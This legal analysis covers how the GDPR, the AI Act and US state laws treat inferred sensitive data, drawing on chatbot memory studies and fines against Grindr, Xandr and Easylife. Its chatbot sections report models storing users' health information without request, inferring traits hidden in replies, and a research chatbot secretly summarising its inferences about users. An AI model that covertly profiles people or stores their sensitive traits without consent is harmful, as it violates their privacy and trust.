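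Some chatbots also keep a "memory", a list of short notes about the user that they consult in later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 such notes from 80 ChatGPT users, who had obtained their data under the GDPR's right of access. Only 4 per cent of the notes followed a request to remember something. OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT should not store sensitive information unless the user explicitly asked. Yet 7 per cent of the notes contained special category data, and 54 per cent of the participants had at least one such note, most often about health. These figures are approximate, because the language model GPT-4o labelled the notes and agreed with human annotators only 74 per cent of the time.

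Dash and colleagues also report that 28 per cent of the notes contained personal data. Under the legal definition the figure would be far higher, because virtually any note linked to a user's account is personal data.

About 84 per cent of the notes were directly grounded in what users had said. Most memories therefore store information that users disclosed themselves, and the main legal problem is consent. Someone who mentions insulin while asking for a recipe has not expressly agreed to let the system record her diabetes for later use. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such memories from inferences. If a user asks for help writing a sick leave request, a memory might record that she asked, while an inference might be that she has a chronic illness. A stored inference of that kind is as clear a case for Article 9 as Austrian Post's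 labels and, unlike most inferences, is one the user can ask to see.

Monteiro and colleagues showed 18 ChatGPT users 215 inferences drawn from the users' own histories, and the users reacted with curiosity more often than with distress. They were comfortable with the provider using the inferences, but much less comfortable with advertisers using them. The sample is tiny, but this difference fits well with a law that requires separate consent for each purpose.

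OpenAI has introduced personalised advertisements based on the context of a conversation. The Digital Services Act's ban on sensitive profiling probably does not cover a private chat, because it applies only to services that publish what their users provide. Matching an advertisement to a chat is riskier than matching it to an article, because a logged-in user's question about her own glucose level is health data, while an article about glucose monitors reveals nothing about its readers. A provider that uses the question to choose an advertisement needs her explicit consent, even if it builds no profile.

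Estimates of age and mood mostly fall outside Article 9. The article does not list age, although a wrong estimate can be a nuisance, and the model in the donated-history study placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. About half of the notes that Dash and colleagues examined contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure when making career decisions. A fear of failure is not an illness, but a note that a user seems clinically depressed would be health data. The Commission reads the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions as not applying to typed words, even at work.

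### Replies that give somebody away

An assistant that writes to other people for its user can reveal a sensitive fact without stating it. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) added signs of one sensitive trait, such as diabetes, Judaism or financial distress, to the records of invented users. They gave the records to five recent models and had them answer routine messages about hotels, travel and meals. A separate model then read only the reply and tried to guess the trait. The researchers subtracted the guesses that were also correct when the records lacked those signs.

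When instructed to protect privacy, GPT-6.1-Sol never named the trait, but the reader still guessed it within three tries in 25 per cent of cases. A case counted if any of five sample replies gave the trait away. The figure was about 16 per cent for Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The replies revealed the trait through requests such as those for a low-sugar breakfast or a refrigerator for medical supplies.

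A hotel that receives such a request holds data from which it can deduce an illness, much as the pharmacy did in *Lindenapotheke*. A user who asks an assistant to book a room has not given explicit consent for it to tell the hotel about their diabetes. The assistant could have asked whether the room had a refrigerator without mentioning medicine. The privacy instruction reduced the share of GPT-6.1-Sol's replies that met all the user's relevant needs only slightly, from 95.1 to 94.8 per cent.

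Users can also ask about someone else, for example by pasting in a colleague's posts and asking whether he is gay. The GDPR does not apply to purely personal activities, so it may not apply to the user, but that exception does not protect the company that runs the chatbot. The company could cite *GC and Others* if the chatbot merely finds and summarises a public article. That comparison fails when the chatbot makes the guess itself, because there is no other publisher to hold responsible and the company has the power to train the model to decline. In 2023 Staab and colleagues found that models seldom declined requests to profile somebody. Meta's models refused none of the requests, and Google's refused the most, at about 11 per cent.

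### A guess that nobody sees

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for a dinner menu without raw fish or soft cheese, and the chatbot also leaves out wine. The model may have treated her as pregnant, but the output did not mention pregnancy and the model stored nothing. The Court of Justice has not decided whether such an unstated and unstored inference is processing of special category data.

It is uncertain whether a language model forms a guess about a sensitive trait when it does not state one. Researchers look for such guesses with probes, small classifiers used to predict a trait from the numbers a model computes while it processes text. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) found that probes could recover details users had stated about themselves throughout a long conversation, with over 90 per cent accuracy for a Llama model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026)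 looked for the individual neurons involved when a model inferred that a user who enjoyed lifting heavy weights was male. But the researchers had asked the model to fill in a form with a field for gender, so the model stated its guess.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a simple program that only counted words and letter combinations in users' conversations inferred their age, gender, education and social status with accuracies of 0.92 to 0.98. Earlier probes of language models had scored 0.94 to 0.98 on the same conversations. The probes may therefore have been detecting the wording rather than a representation of the user inside the model. The model may still contain such a representation, but high accuracy cannot prove that it does.

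If the model does form a guess, one argument for applying Article 9 is that the GDPR's definition of processing does not require anyone to store or read the result. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) has applied this strictly to cameras. Under its guidelines on video devices, a hotel that scans every face to spot its VIPs also needs consent from the other guests, although it has no interest in them. The EDPB's opinion on AI models adds that information can relate to a person even in a form that only a machine can read. That passage concerns people in the training data, but it would be odd not to apply the principle to the person typing as well. If Article 9 covered only guesses put into words, a company could also evade it by acting on sensitive guesses that its software never stated.

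On the other side, Article 9 bans processing certain kinds of data, and it is doubtful whether a pattern of numbers that lasts a fraction of a second and that nobody can interpret "reveals" anything. Nobody designed the model's numbers to represent pregnancy, unlike the template that the hotel's camera creates to identify a face. If every such correlation counted, a chatbot would need explicit consent to answer almost any personal question, and it could never get that consent from the relatives and colleagues whom users mention. The rights to access and rectification would also be meaningless, because the numbers vanish before anyone can ask for them.

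Looking first at the message itself resolves part of the dispute. A question about insulin doses is health data when it arrives, whatever the model infers from it. The model's unstated inference matters only when the model can infer something sensitive from a message that an ordinary reader could not.

In those cases, it is better to look at the effect of the guess. Under *Nowak*, information can relate to a person through its effect on them. A pattern that changes nothing in the reply affects nobody, so there is little reason to regulate it. If the model gives worse loan advice to users whose phrasing suggests a certain ethnic origin, it treats them differently because of an inferred trait, and Article 9 should apply. Regulators can test for this without examining the model's internals. *DAIQ* (2025) compared GPT-4.1's neutral answers with the answers it gave when told that the asker was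 a man or a woman, and a regulator could do the same with signs of religion or illness. The drawback is that a ban that normally applies before any harm would then depend on finding an effect.

A guess that the model writes down is easier to classify, even if the user never sees it. Many current models draft their reasoning in words before they answer, and providers may hide or log those drafts. Staab and colleagues built a chatbot that kept a hidden running summary of what it had inferred about the user. In simulated conversations, it correctly inferred place of residence, age and sex 59 per cent of the time. A draft that reads "the user is probably pregnant" is a statement about an identifiable person's health, so Article 9 should apply to it as it does to a label in a shop's database, even if the provider deletes the draft a second later.

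## Enforcement in Europe: dating apps, advertising and shopping data

European regulators have mostly applied Article 9 to techniques much simpler than language models. In the case they have argued most thoroughly, the name of an app on someone's phone revealed the sensitive fact.

### What using Grindr reveals

Grindr is an American dating app that describes itself as the largest social networking app for "gay, bi, trans, and queer people". In January 2020 the Norwegian Consumer Council complained about it to Datatilsynet, the data protection authority in Norway, which is outside the European Union but applies the GDPR as a member of the European Economic Area. A security firm working for the Council had recorded what the app sent to advertising companies. PPC Land's *Norwegian court upholds €6.5m Grindr fine for data sharing violations* lists the data sent as the user's advertising identifier,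 IP address, location, age and gender, and an app ID showing that the data came from Grindr. Grindr had between seven and ten advertising partners, and one of them, MoPub, had 160 partners of its own.

Some advertising requests also contained keywords such as "gay" and "bi". Datatilsynet accepted in *Administrative Fine Against Grindr LLC* (2021) that these described the app in general and not a particular user. The case therefore depended on whether telling an advertiser that somebody uses Grindr discloses data concerning that person's sexual orientation.

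Grindr argued that using its app does not reveal a person's sexual orientation, because a user might be gay, bisexual, pansexual or a curious heterosexual. Datatilsynet replied that Article 9 does not require anyone to learn a person's exact orientation. It said that using the app strongly indicates that someone belongs to a sexual minority, that the press and the public see it that way, and that people can suffer discrimination even if nobody knows which minority they belong to. It mentioned asylum seekers who might have to return to a country that persecutes gay people. The authority was slightly careless about trans users, since being trans is not a sexual orientation, but this hardly matters because few people join Grindr to meet someone of the opposite sex.

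The company also relied on intent. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines on video surveillance, footage of someone in a wheelchair isn't special category data as long as nobody uses it to deduce such data. Datatilsynet answered that those guidelines cover footage that reveals something sensitive by coincidence. A camera inside a mosque or a cancer ward would reveal sensitive facts all the time, even if its owner cared only about security, and the authority considered Grindr's data more like that. This distinction explains why an ordinary shop's camera and a gay dating app's user list deserve different treatment, whatever either controller intended. The Court of Justice has since held in *Meta* that intent is irrelevant.

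Grindr's claim that advertisers would not use the information was weak, because its own website invited them to "connect with" a "queer audience". In September 2021 it had also announced a setting for users who did not want their use of Grindr to lead to LGBTQ+ advertisements elsewhere. The company said that advertising firms often hid an app's name from bidders, but a year earlier it had told the authority that hardly any advertiser would buy space on an unknown app.

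Users had also not manifestly made their orientation public by creating a profile. They could not search the app for a particular person, and it mainly showed profiles to users nearby. In a survey of 500 Norwegian profiles by the broadcaster NRK, only about half showed a face. Datatilsynet saw a clear difference between revealing one's orientation to a community of peers and revealing it to everyone.

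Grindr's best objection was that this reasoning would also cover gay-friendly hotels, specialist travel agencies and many other businesses. The authority said that most of these examples were weaker indications, but did not explain how weak an indication has to be to fall outside the rule. A booking at a gay-friendly hotel probably reveals little, since such hotels welcome everybody, but a subscription to a gay magazine is harder to distinguish from a Grindr account.

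Grindr could have been fined without the Article 9 finding. It needed consent for this kind of tracking whatever the data revealed, and the consent it obtained was invalid because users had to accept the entire privacy policy to get into the app. They could upgrade to a version without third-party advertisements, at about a dollar a day, but only after accepting. A dating app for straight people with the same sign-up screen would also have broken the law. The Article 9 finding added a further breach and a reason to treat the case as more serious.

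### Four rounds of review

Datatilsynet told Grindr in January 2021 that it planned to fine it 100 million kroner. According to The Nomad Today, the regulator reduced the amount after receiving further information, and in December 2021 it fined Grindr 65 million kroner (about 6.5 million euros). The fine covered conduct from July 2018, when the GDPR took effect in Norway, to 7 April 2020, the day before Grindr introduced a new consent system.

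After Grindr appealed, Datatilsynet reconsidered the case and upheld its decision. The Privacy Appeals Board confirmed the fine in September 2023, as the Norwegian Consumer Council's *€ 5,8 million fine for Grindr* (2023) reports. Grindr sued the state, and Oslo tingrett (2024), the Oslo District Court, ruled against the company on 1 July 2024. The Borgarting Court of Appeal dismissed Grindr's appeal on 21 October 2025.

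PPC Land quotes the appeal court as holding that the app ID is information about both "sexual relations" and "sexual orientation". The court also found that Grindr had acted intentionally, because the people running it knew what they were sharing and had chosen how to ask for consent. Grindr argued that the whole industry worked this way, but the judges thought that widespread violations made a deterrent more necessary. This is hard on a company that regulators happened to pick, but treating common violations more leniently would reward companies for breaking the law together.

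CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Norway* (2026) reports that Grindr did not appeal further, so the 65 million kroner fine is final.

### Why Spain closed its file

Grindr had no office in the European Economic Area that would have made one authority responsible for the whole area, so each country's authority could reach its own decision. The Spanish authority, the AEPD, received a complaint from Rights International Spain in March 2020, based on the same Norwegian research. It closed the case without a penalty.

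Norway had fined Grindr for its old consent system. The AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, examined only the new system because Grindr had introduced it a month after the complaint arrived. In the new system, sharing with advertisers was off by default and users could choose each purpose separately. The AEPD found nothing that appeared to break the law, and it called the complaint generic and unsupported by evidence. Its *Resolución de archivo de actuaciones* therefore doesn't give much support for describing the two outcomes as a disagreement over whether using Grindr reveals a sexual orientation, as people sometimes do.

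The AEPD quoted Article 9 and then repeated Grindr's statements that the app has no profile field for sexual orientation, that heterosexual people use it too, and that installing it does not reveal a specific orientation. The AEPD did not say whether it agreed. Its decision also summarises Norway's opposing preliminary view that the labels sent to advertisers could reveal sexual orientation whether or not they were accurate.

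So the two authorities reached different outcomes without contradicting each other on the law. The Spanish decision is still unsatisfactory because, if using the app counts as data about sexual orientation, even the new system needed explicit consent. The AEPD should have asked whether an ordinary opt-in met that standard. The AEPD had also closed an earlier file on Grindr that three consumer organisations had started.

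Like Spain's AEPD, other authorities did little about Grindr. When the AEPD asked what they were doing, 17 replied that they had received no complaints and opened no investigation. France had two complaints but had not yet acted on them. Users in Berlin and Dublin had the same rights as users in Oslo, but no consumer organisation had brought a case to their local authorities.

### Xandr and the advertising auction

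The Consumer Council had also complained about companies that received Grindr's data, including Xandr, formerly AppNexus and now part of Microsoft. Xandr ran auctions known as real-time bidding. When someone opens an app with advertising space to fill, the app sends out a request for bids, typically with the app's name and the phone's advertising identifier. Companies acting for advertisers receive the request, look up what they know about that phone and bid within a fraction of a second. The app shows the highest bidder's advertisement, but the losing bidders also receive the data.

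Xandr sold advertising space on behalf of apps, as a supply-side platform, and bought it on behalf of advertisers, as a demand-side platform. On 2 October 2026 Datatilsynet fined it 92 million kroner. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000* (2026), the authority found it proven that Xandr had processed at least the fact that individuals used Grindr, their advertising identifiers and their IP addresses. It treated these as data concerning sexual orientation, as it had in the case against Grindr.

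Xandr, which never dealt with Grindr's users, argued that it merely followed Grindr's instructions and that Grindr had to obtain consent (Rijo, 2026, *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows*). Datatilsynet found that Xandr made its own decisions about the data and profited from them. It was therefore a joint controller in both its roles, meaning that it shared responsibility for deciding why and how to process the data. The consent Grindr had collected was invalid, so Xandr had no valid consent either. The authority said that "accountability cannot be outsourced" and that each joint controller must check for itself that the consent is valid and covers its own processing.

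This part of the decision matters more for the advertising industry than the finding on sexual orientation. An exchange that serves thousands of apps cannot easily inspect every sign-up screen, but it could start with apps whose names reveal something about their users. Grindr would have been among the first, and checking its sign-up screen would have shown that users had no way to refuse.

Rijo found in the 54-page decision that Xandr had deleted documentation about its handling of Grindr users' data while it knew it was under investigation. This was not in the authority's announcement. Rijo also found that the fine in the decision was about 8.5 million euros, slightly less than the 8.6 million in the announcement.

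Datatilsynet calculated the fine from Xandr's own revenue, which meant a maximum of 20 million euros. A maximum based on four per cent of Microsoft's turnover would have been billions of euros. Microsoft bought Xandr only in June 2022, two years after the period under investigation, but the approach still contrasts sharply with the Austrian Post case, in which the court used the whole group's revenue. The fine is nevertheless Norway's largest under the GDPR. According to CMS, the authority's entire budget for 2026 is also 92 million kroner, although the fine goes to the treasury.

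Chen (2026), in *Norway fined a Microsoft subsidiary $9.6 million*, reported on 12 October that Xandr had three weeks to appeal to the Privacy Appeals Board. If it has appealed, the fine could still change.

### Easylife's trigger products

The European case closest to Target's pregnancy predictions involved Easylife, a British company that sold household goods by catalogue. The ICO found that Easylife treated 80 of the 122 products in its Health Club catalogue as "trigger products". If a customer bought a jar opener or a dinner tray, Easylife assumed they had arthritis and arranged a phone call to sell them glucosamine patches for their joints.

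In October 2022 the ICO fined Easylife 1.35 million pounds for profiling 145,400 customers in this way without their consent. It separately fined the company 130,000 pounds for making more than 1.3 million unwanted marketing calls. The ICO discovered the profiling while investigating the calls, and described it as "invisible" because customers did not know about it.

A jar opener is poor evidence of arthritis, because people also buy one for a parent with weak hands or to open a stuck lid. But even under the ICO's older guidance, a guess could fall under Article 9 if the organisation meant to treat people differently because of it. Easylife clearly did, so the ICO did not have to establish how many customers had arthritis. The company's list of triggers was excellent evidence of its purpose. A shop whose software had learned the same links without a list would have been much harder to catch.

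Easylife appealed to a tribunal. In March 2023 the ICO agreed to reduce the larger fine by about 81 per cent to 250,000 pounds, or less than two pounds per customer. The ICO said that it had reconsidered the amount in light of the points Easylife raised in its appeal, and that the company had stopped the unlawful profiling. The settlement left the finding of a breach in place but ended the litigation, so no court has examined the ICO's view that a purchase of kitchen equipment can produce health data.

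### Health websites and pharmacies

Other health cases concern what websites pass on about their visitors. *33.000 Euro Bußgeld gegen Mindemo Oy* (Holzhofer, 2026), an entry in a German database of fines, records a 33,000 euro fine against the Finnish company Mindemo on 8 October 2026. The company had passed health data to third parties through cookies, the small files that let advertising and analytics firms recognise a browser. The case concerns disclosure, and a tracking company that learns which health page somebody visited can guess the reason without a model.

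The French data protection authority, the CNIL, fined the health website Doctissimo 380,000 euros in May 2023, including 100,000 euros for cookie violations under a separate law. The CNIL found that the site had collected answers to its health quizzes without explicit consent. Users had entered the sensitive information themselves, so the CNIL did not need to consider inference.

Sweden's data protection authority dealt with data much closer to those in *Lindenapotheke*. In August 2024 it fined two pharmacies, Apoteket (37 million kronor) and Apohem (8 million kronor), because a tracking tool on their websites had sent Meta information about customers and their purchases. It based the fines on inadequate security, not on Article 9. After the Court of Justice ruled on pharmacy orders in *Lindenapotheke* in October 2024, an authority could more confidently treat the purchases themselves as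 health data.

CMS describes similar cases in Norway, where the data protection authority, Datatilsynet, acted against six websites in 2025. The sites used tracking pixels (invisible images that report a visit to another company), which disclosed visitors' data without a valid legal basis. Datatilsynet considered it particularly serious that some of the sites dealt with children or sensitive topics.

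### Facebook's interest labels

In all these cases, the sensitive fact is easy to infer. Advertising platforms have made far more inferences by analysing what people click on, and much of the evidence about these inferences comes from researchers.

For their 2018 paper *Unveiling and Quantifying Facebook Exploitation of Sensitive Personal Data for Advertising Purposes*, José González Cabañas, Ángel Cuevas and Rubén Cuevas used a browser extension to collect the interest labels that Facebook had assigned to more than 4,500 volunteers. They found about 126,000 different labels. Software narrowed these down, and a panel of 12 people judged 2,092 of the remaining labels to be potentially sensitive, including "Islam" and "homosexuality". Using Facebook's advertising tools, the researchers estimated that 73 per cent of Facebook users in the EU, or about 40 per cent of the EU's population, had at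 least one of the 500 most common of these 2,092 labels.

The study shows how widely Facebook assigned such labels just before the GDPR applied, but not whether the labels were right or whether each revealed a trait. Someone interested in "pregnancy" may be a midwife, and a user needed only one of 500 labels to be counted. The labels pose a risk even if many are wrong. The researchers estimated that an attacker could use targeted advertisements to lure people with a sensitive label into identifying themselves, at a cost of as little as 1.5 cents per person.

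Regulators had reached similar conclusions under the older law. In 2017 the Spanish authority fined Facebook 1.2 million euros, partly for using data on ideology, religious beliefs and other protected matters for advertising without express consent. This makes it more surprising that the authority did not address Article 9 in the later Grindr case. Also in 2017, the Dutch authority found that Facebook had let advertisers target people by sexual preference.

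In January 2022, Meta removed many of these labels for advertisers, including ones about health causes, sexual orientation, religious groups and political beliefs. It insisted that the labels had reflected people's interactions with content, not their personal characteristics. Advertisers can no longer select a removed label, but the system that decides who sees each advertisement may still learn that certain users respond to certain products.

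### The Commission's own campaign

One of the few regulatory decisions on interest targeting concerned the European Commission. In September 2023 the Commission paid for posts on X promoting its proposed law against child sexual abuse material. Critics feared the law would lead to the scanning of private messages. The Commission excluded users from the ads' audience if they were interested in keywords connected with, among other things, Marine Le Pen, the German party AfD and Christianity. noyb complained on behalf of a Dutch user.

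In December 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that the Commission had processed special category data unlawfully. The EDPS applied the regulation that binds EU institutions, whose rule on sensitive data matches Article 9. It issued a reprimand but no fine. It can fine an institution only for disobeying one of its orders, and the campaign was already over.

The Commission had used the keywords to exclude people. That should make no difference, because software has to sort everyone by whether they appear to support a party before it can exclude those who do. The Austrian court had made a similar point when it held that indifference to a party is also a political attitude. The case also suggests that this kind of targeting had become ordinary, since the body that proposed the GDPR used it to promote another law.

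noyb has also complained to the Dutch authority about X's part in the campaign. Its other complaints include one from July 2024 against Xandr, which Meyer (2024), in *Microsoft ad-tech subsidiary is breaking EU law*, reported at the time. According to noyb, Xandr had not granted a single request for access or deletion in 2022. The data that one person obtained from a supplier of Xandr described him as both male and female and put him in several incompatible age groups. A year earlier the news organisation The Markup had found a list of some 650,000 audience segments on Xandr's website, including heavy buyers of pregnancy tests and people prone to depression. The Norwegian fine did not concern any of these segments. It punished Xandr for knowing the name of an app.

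In December 2025 noyb complained to the Austrian authority about TikTok, Grindr and the data company AppsFlyer, after a man learned that TikTok had information about his use of Grindr. If the facts alleged in the complaint are correct, the Norwegian reasoning seems to apply directly.

### The cases side by side

| First decision | Authority and controller | Sensitive fact, and what it came from | Result on Article 9 | Amount, after any known reduction |
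|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Austria, Austrian Post | Political opinion, from age, address and similar details | Breach | 18 million euros, cut to 13 million |
| 2021 | Spain, Grindr | Sexual orientation, from use of the app | No finding, file closed | None |
| December 2021 | Norway, Grindr | Sexual orientation, from use of the app | Breach | 65 million kroner, upheld |
| October 2022 | United Kingdom, Easylife | Health, from products bought | Breach | 1.35 million pounds, cut to 250,000 |
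| May 2023 | France, Doctissimo | Health, from quiz answers | Breach | 380,000 euros, including 100,000 for cookies |
| December 2024 | EDPS, European Commission | Political opinion and religion, from interests on X | Breach of the equivalent rule | Reprimand |
| October 2026 | Norway, Xandr | Sexual orientation, from use of Grindr | Breach | 92 million kroner, open to appeal when announced |
| October 2026 | Finland, Mindemo | Health, from data passed on through cookies | Recorded as a disclosure of health data | 33,000 euros |

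The table omits the Swedish pharmacy fines because they were for security failures. It also omits some much larger advertising fines that were not based on the rules for special category data. In January 2023 the Irish authority fined Meta 390 million euros for relying on its contract with users to justify personalised advertising and for failing to explain this clearly. noyb's 2018 complaints had also raised special category data, and the European Data Protection Board told the Irish authority to investigate that question. The authority asked the EU's General Court to annul the instruction and lost in January 2025. In October 2024 the authority fined LinkedIn 310 million euros, again for lacking a valid legal basis and for unfair and opaque processing.

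Authorities have good reason to prefer such grounds, because if a company has no valid consent for any personalised advertising, they can stop the advertising without arguing about which interests reveal a person's religion. As a result, the largest platforms have paid hundreds of millions of euros in fines in cases that did not settle the legal status of their inferences.

### Slow cases and missing traits

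The fines came long after the conduct. The Grindr case took five years and nine months from complaint to final judgment, and the Xandr case took more than six and a half years to reach a first decision. The practice had already ended in April 2020. The Austrian Post case lasted more than seven years. CMS reports that Datatilsynet has about 70 employees and imposed only six fines in 2024, so a 54-page decision on a single advertising company is a considerable amount of work for an agency of its size.

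After the companies appealed, Austrian Post's fine fell by 28 per cent and Easylife's by far more. Grindr's did not change, although Datatilsynet had already lowered it by 35 per cent before imposing it. None of the final outcomes in these cases rejected the authority's view that the data were sensitive under Article 9.

Only the Austrian Post case clearly depended on a statistical prediction about named people. Easylife used a fixed list of products. Grindr and Xandr passed on a fact whose meaning any reader would understand. The EDPS case concerned keywords that the Commission could pick from X's advertising tools.

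This pattern probably reflects the available evidence more than how often companies predict sensitive traits. A security firm can record an app's name as it leaves a phone, but an outsider cannot watch a company's model produce a score. The ICO found Easylife's profiling while looking for something else, and the press revealed Austrian Post's scores. Customers rarely complain about a prediction they have never seen, so authorities that depend on complaints will mostly receive cases where outsiders can see the sensitive fact.

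No case in the table concerns trade union membership, genetic data or ethnic origin, and religion appears only in the Commission's keywords. A case about origin can be decided without Article 9, as the best-known Dutch one was. In December 2021 the Dutch authority fined the country's tax administration 2.75 million euros, partly because a risk model for childcare benefits had used an applicant's nationality, Dutch or not, as an indicator. The authority called the processing discriminatory. Nationality is not on the Article 9 list, and the authority could punish its use under the GDPR's general rules on lawful and fair processing without deciding whether it also revealed ethnic origin.

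## The United States and other countries

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy statute, as Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra note in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The federal law that protects health records held by hospitals and insurers doesn't cover a shop that guesses who is pregnant. The shop may still face limits under state privacy laws and from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices.

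### California: a right to see the inference

The California Consumer Privacy Act, in force since 2020, is unusual in that it explicitly mentions inferences. Its definition of personal information includes "inferences drawn from any of the information identified" in a list that includes purchases and location, if a business uses those inferences to "create a profile about a consumer".

A member of the state assembly asked the Attorney General whether people could demand to see inferences that a business had generated itself. *Opinion No. 20-303* (Bonta and Lee, 2022), issued in March, concluded that they could. A business must disclose an inference that it drew from any of the listed information and used to predict a characteristic of the consumer. A shop that works out a nine-digit postcode to deliver a parcel and then deletes it has nothing to disclose. The rule applies even if the source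 data were public, so a business may have to disclose an inference from tax rolls when it need not disclose the tax rolls themselves.

The main counterargument was that a business creates its inferences rather than collects them. Bonta and Lee replied that the Act gives access to information collected "about" the consumer, which is wider than information collected from her. That is a good reading of the access right, but the right to deletion covers only what a business collected *from* the consumer. A woman can therefore insist on seeing her pregnancy score but has a weaker claim to have it erased. Since 2023 she has also been able to have inaccurate information corrected, but that doesn't help her if the inference is accurate.

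Businesses had warned that disclosure would expose trade secrets. According to the opinion, the Act protects real trade secrets, but a business has to disclose only the individual results of its algorithm, not the algorithm itself. A blanket claim that everything is proprietary isn't enough to withhold those results. Californians can therefore learn what a business inferred about them but not how, whereas the Court of Justice gave CK a right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. State regulations due to apply from January 2027 narrow this gap for automated decisions on matters such as loans and jobs.

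Voters added sensitive personal information as a separate category in a 2020 ballot measure. It includes information that "reveals" racial or ethnic origin, religious beliefs or union membership, and information "collected and analyzed concerning a consumer's health". Consumers can tell a business to limit its use of such information, but the business does not need their consent beforehand. This right does not apply if the business collects or processes the information "without the purpose of inferring characteristics about a consumer".

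California's statute uses the purpose test that the Court of Justice rejected in *Meta*. Surnames, addresses and staff photographs therefore cause no difficulty as long as nobody uses them to draw inferences about people. But the customer has to object to an inference she probably doesn't know about, and data with obvious implications get no extra protection from this right while they are only being stored. Political opinions aren't on the list of sensitive information, so Austrian Post's party affinities would be ordinary personal information in California, which a resident could see and stop the company from selling.

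A 2024 amendment added neural data, meaning measurements of a person's nervous system, but excluded anything "inferred from nonneural information". The new category therefore covers stress measured by a headband but not the same stress guessed by software from typing. Regulations in force since January 2026 do cover some inferences. They require a business to assess the risks before it uses software to infer traits such as health from somebody's presence at a sensitive location, for example a clinic or a place of worship.

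### Healthline's article titles

The best-known Californian case on inferred health information concerned the website Healthline. Trackers on its pages passed visitors' data to advertising companies, including the titles of articles they were reading. The California Attorney General's *On Data Privacy Day, Attorney General Bonta Focuses on Surveillance Pricing* (2026) describes these titles as data suggesting that a person may have a serious health condition. The state also accused Healthline of failing to honour requests to opt out of targeted advertising.

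The company settled for $1.55 million in July 2025 without admitting liability. Greenberg Traurig's *California CCPA Settlement* calls the case the first American privacy enforcement action in which a regulator fined a company for disclosing inferred sensitive information rather than explicit health information.

That description is slightly overstated. Marmor and Shively (2025), in *California Attorney General Enters $1.55 Million CCPA Settlement with Healthline Media*, point out that the state's complaint avoided the question of whether the titles were "sensitive personal information" under the statute. The state relied instead on purpose limitation, the principle that a business may use data only in ways consumers would reasonably expect. The court's order also leaves the question open, since its section on sensitive information begins with what Healthline must do "should" it disclose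 any.

San Francisco County Superior Court's *Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2025) prohibits Healthline from selling or sharing personal information in a way that reveals to the recipient that someone is viewing a "diagnosed medical condition article". This is an article whose title or web address indicates that the reader already has a diagnosis. One listed example is "Newly Diagnosed with HIV? Important Things to Know". The prohibition does not cover articles of general interest, even if many of their readers are ill.

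This rule is easier for an advertising department to apply than a test based on what each page reveals. But it doesn't protect a woman who spends a week reading about the early symptoms of multiple sclerosis, and it doesn't cover what Healthline may infer for its own use. Under *Meta*, a European court would have to consider whether those visits allowed someone to learn about her health. The European approach protects her better but leaves the website much less certain about what it may legally do.

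In January 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office began asking large retailers, grocers and hotels whether they use shopping history, location or "inferential" data to charge people different prices.

### Colorado, Washington and Virginia

State privacy laws often regulate the data companies collect but not what they infer from it, as an article in StateScoop reports. Colorado and Washington, however, have both addressed inference explicitly.

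Colorado's statute requires consent for data "revealing" a sensitive trait. The Colorado Department of Law's *Colorado Privacy Act Regulations* resolve most of the dispute over what "revealing" covers by including "sensitive data inferences". These are inferences that a controller makes from personal data, alone or combined with other data, and that are "used to indicate" someone's race or ethnicity, religion, state of health, sex life, sexual orientation or citizenship.

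The rules give location data as an example. A record that a phone was at a mosque becomes sensitive under this heading when a company uses it to infer that the owner visited the mosque and, from that, the owner's religion. The rule's emphasis on use is similar to the British regulator's test, and the definition does not require the inference to be correct or even likely. In 2025 the legislature added precise location data to the statute's list, so the consent requirement now applies even if a company does not analyse the data.

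The Colorado Department of Law's *Duty Regarding Sensitive Data*, as it stood in September 2024, contains an exception with no counterpart in the GDPR. A controller can make a sensitive inference about someone over 13 without consent if the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable consumer and the controller deletes the inference within 24 hours, does not share it, and uses the data only for the purpose it disclosed. A chatbot that leaves wine out of a menu because the user seems to be pregnant might qualify. This is a sensible way to handle fleeting guesses, although an inference could still affect the person before it is deleted, and outsiders will have difficulty verifying the deletion.

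Colorado also gives people access to inferences and marketing profiles, and the controller must avoid "incomprehensible internal codes". For example, a shop that labels pregnant customers "segment 14" has to explain what that label means. Connecticut amended its law to add a right to see inferences, effective July 2026.

The Colorado Department of Law has been revising its rules, and its *Version 2 of Proposed Draft Amendments to the CPA Rules* (2025) includes changes to the definition of biometric data. The list of inferences above leaves out political opinions and union membership, which is a large gap for a European reader.

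Washington's My Health My Data Act, which has applied to most businesses since March 2024, covers only health data but defines them very broadly. They include information that is "derived or extrapolated from nonhealth information" and that a business uses to link a person with a health condition. The statute's examples include proxy, derivative, inferred and "emergent" data, including data produced by machine learning. A business needs consent to collect or share health data unless it needs the data to provide what the consumer requested, and it needs a separate signed authorisation to sell them. Consumers can sue under the act, which they generally cannot do under other states' comprehensive privacy laws. The first such suit, filed against Amazon in February 2025, concerned location data gathered through other companies' apps.

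Under the Washington Act's wording, a company would struggle to defend a score by arguing that it is only a guess. The Act covers only health information, however, so the same company could infer its customers' religion without breaching it. Customers can sue under the Act, as can the state, so a business that is unsure whether a product reveals something about health has to consider the risk of customer lawsuits.

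It is unclear whether Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act, the model for many other states' laws, covers inferences. The Act requires consent to process data "revealing" a "mental or physical health diagnosis", but it doesn't mention inferences, and clinicians normally make diagnoses. A shop that labels a customer "diabetes likely" could reasonably argue that the label is not a diagnosis and doesn't reveal one. A regulator could reply that a label naming a disease reveals a diagnosis in any ordinary sense. Unlike Colorado, Virginia has no rules to settle this.

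### One pregnancy score in four states

If a large retailer records that a customer is probably pregnant, based on her purchases of unscented lotion, cotton balls and vitamins, its legal duties depend on where she lives.

| State | Her purchase records | The pregnancy score | What the retailer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Ordinary personal information | Personal information, and probably sensitive because the retailer analysed her purchases to learn about her health | Show her the score on request and limit its use if she objects |
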